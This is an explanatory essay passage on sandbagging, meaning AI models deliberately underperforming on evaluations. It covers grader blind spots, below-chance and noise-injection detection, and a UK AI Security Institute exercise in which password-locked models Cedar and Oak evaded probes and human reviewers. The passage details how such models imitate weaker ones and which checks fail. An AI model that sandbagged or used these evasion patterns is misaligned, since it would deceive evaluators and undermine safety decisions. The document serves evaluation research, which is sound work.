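A model can also distinguish inputs without being fully competent. A program that copied its input would pass the echo test without understanding anything. If the inputs 2 and 3 require different answers, a model must tell them apart to get both right, but it may tell them apart and still get both wrong.

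A model's imitation of a weaker model is undetectable only on inputs where their outputs match exactly. A model that matched the weaker one on every possible input would never use its hidden skill unless someone changed its parameters. A model that did badly in tests and well in ordinary use would be more worrying, but its outputs would differ from the weaker model's on some inputs. Records of ordinary use could reveal the difference, though perhaps only after the model had done harm.

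### Graders who miss good work

An evaluator can also underestimate a model that hides nothing. Mahran gives the example of a judge who marks worked solutions by reading only the final answer, a digit from 0 to 9. The reasoning behind each answer can be valid or flawed, so there are 20 kinds of solution, but the judge can distinguish only 10. If one model reasons correctly and another reaches the same answers through flawed reasoning, they receive the same marks. The better model's skill is visible in its written reasoning, but the judge does not recognise it.

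Testers therefore have a reason to keep a model's full answers as well as its scores. A better judge could regrade the saved answers and find valid reasoning that the first judge overlooked, much as physicists saw differences that social scientists missed in Collins's test. If the model had withheld the skill, however, its saved answers might contain no evidence of it.

A second judge helps only if it detects a difference that the first one misses. A judge that reads only the reasoning would be useful, because together the two judges can distinguish all 20 kinds of solution. Asking the same AI judge ten times can average out random errors, but it cannot reveal a difference that this judge never detects.

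Using several AI judges may help less than it seems. Mahran cites Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that the mistakes of more capable models are becoming more alike. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* similarly warns that agreement among Anthropic's evaluators may reflect shared assumptions, because most of them come from the same family of models.

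A judge who cannot assess work directly can sometimes compare its results. A chess beginner can find out which of two grandmasters is stronger by having them play each other many times. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. A flaw that the judge would not have found alone may be obvious once one of the systems points it out. Mahran's theory does not cover this arrangement.

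### Signs of an imperfect imitation

Real sandbagging may be easier to detect than a perfect imitation of inability. Psychologists use multiple-choice tests to detect people who fake an impairment. Someone who doesn't know the answers should score about as well as chance, so someone who scores much worse probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. With four options per question, random guessing would get 20 questions in a row wrong only about once in 300 tries.

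*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this method on small language models instructed to underperform. The models favoured certain answer positions rather than systematically avoiding the correct answers, so the method did not catch them. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. Such a pattern could reveal crude sandbagging, but only if honest weak models do not show similar patterns.

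Another method is to add random noise to a model's parameters. Noise normally worsens a model's performance, but Tice and colleagues (2025) found that it can improve a sandbagging model's, probably because it disrupts the sandbagging before it destroys the skill. When they instructed models to underperform, noise significantly raised scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. It also raised the scores of two models they had trained to underperform unless given a password.

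The evidence was weaker for Mistral Large, which was told to do its best but found a note giving it a reason to underperform. Its best noisy version scored about 1.5 times as high as the original. However, choosing the best of many noisy versions can also, by luck, produce a higher score for a model that isn't underperforming on purpose.

Mahran's result does not rule out this method, because his proof covers a model that stays the same and noise changes the model. He expects noise to work less well on tasks that need many layers of processing, since it may destroy the skill as soon as it disrupts the sandbagging. Tice and colleagues also warn that the effect may be weaker on harder tests.

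### Testers against sandbagging models

Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested sandbagging detection in an exercise between two teams. The first team prepared five models and used password locks to make two of them, Cedar and Oak, sandbag. Cedar imitated a weaker model on a wide range of tasks, while Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking puzzles. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them had harmless quirks that might look suspicious, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning.

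The second team had to identify the sandbagging models. In the first stage, it had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table gives the team's estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Estimate after stage 1 | Estimate after stage 2 |
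|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

After the first stage, the team concluded that only Cedar, of the five models, was fit to deploy. It was right only about Oak. After the second stage, it was right about Cedar and Maple but wrong about Oak. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get at most one right about one time in five, so this exercise cannot establish how well such a team would usually do. The estimates may also have been extreme because winning required at least 90% confidence that each sandbagging model was sandbagging.

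The first-stage mistakes resemble those in Mahran's example. Yew was a copy of a small honest model with extra layers that only made it look larger. The team expected more from a model of that size and became suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. Reading Cedar's answers revealed nothing suspicious, and different prompts improved some honest models more than they improved Cedar.

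One probe did better, giving Cedar high scores on many tests. The team had trained it on the hidden states of models told to be honest or dishonest. However, it also responded to the harmless quirks of other models, and the team did not rely on it. On Oak, probes did not indicate more deception when the model was sandbagging than when it had the password.

Further training was the most effective method. Training on a single correct example of a test task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The team did not have time to try this on Oak's hacking puzzles, but Taylor and colleagues later found that training raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so the gain from training did not show how much Oak had been withholding.

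Training sometimes improved honest models too. Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the team still thought it was sandbagging. Training removed sandbagging more reliably than it identified the models doing it. A tester who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples from the test tasks to remove any sandbagging.

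The evidence for this recommendation is narrow. Both sandbagging models came from the same original model, and the tests had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues think password-trained models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags because of its own goals. The second team did much better in an earlier trial with simpler models, where it caught one of the two sandbagging models by reading its answers and accused no honest model. However, a model that reasons about its strategy in writing might reveal that it is sandbagging.

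### Arguments from inability

Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because it is unable to cause a certain harm. If the evidence comes from tests, the argument runs as follows:

1. To cause the harm, the model would need a certain capability.
2. Testers tried to make the model show that capability, and they saw no sign of it.
3. If the model had the capability, the testers would have seen it.
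4. Therefore the model cannot cause the harm.

Step 3 assumes that the testers used good enough prompts and tools, that the model did not withhold the capability, and that the graders would have recognised it. Mahran concludes that anyone who relies on behavioural evaluation alone must assume that the model cooperated. Asking the model does not help, because although a test can expose a false claim to an ability, a model that denies an ability it has can give wrong answers to match.

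This does not make failed tests worthless. Suppose testers initially think there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. Let q be the chance that a model with the capability would still show no sign of it in testing. After seeing no sign, the testers should put the chance that the model has it at

q / (1 + q)

Suppose a cooperative model with the capability fails a test 5% of the time, while a sandbagging one always fails. The table shows how the result depends on the chance that a capable model would sandbag. The last column assumes that each new test gives a cooperative model an independent chance to succeed.

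| Chance that a capable model would sandbag | Chance it has the capability after one failed test | Lowest this can go with more failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 1% | 6% | 1% |
| 10% | 13% | 9% |
| 50% | 34% | 33% |

Failed tests are strong evidence that a capability is missing if the model is unlikely to be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). If sandbagging is reasonably likely, more tests of the same kind soon stop helping, and the testers need evidence that the model is performing as well as it can. They could train it on correct examples, add noise to its parameters or compare its test results with its ordinary use. A probe can find signs of a hidden skill, but a negative result is weaker evidence because the probe may miss information that the model has.

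If an old, small model repeatedly fails at every part of a task, evaluators can argue convincingly that it lacks the capability, because sandbagging would require an improbably good imitation of weakness. That argument is harder to make for a model that often recognises tests and can underperform selectively when told to. Training on correct examples also becomes less useful if no expert can yet do the dangerous task, because nobody can write the examples.

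Developers can also prepare for a capability before they know whether a model has it. When OpenAI determined that Astra might reach "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the highest level in its safety framework, it strengthened its safeguards and paused work that did not comply with them. It later concluded that Astra had reached that level. The safeguards were already in place by then, so they did not depend on first showing that Astra lacked the capability.
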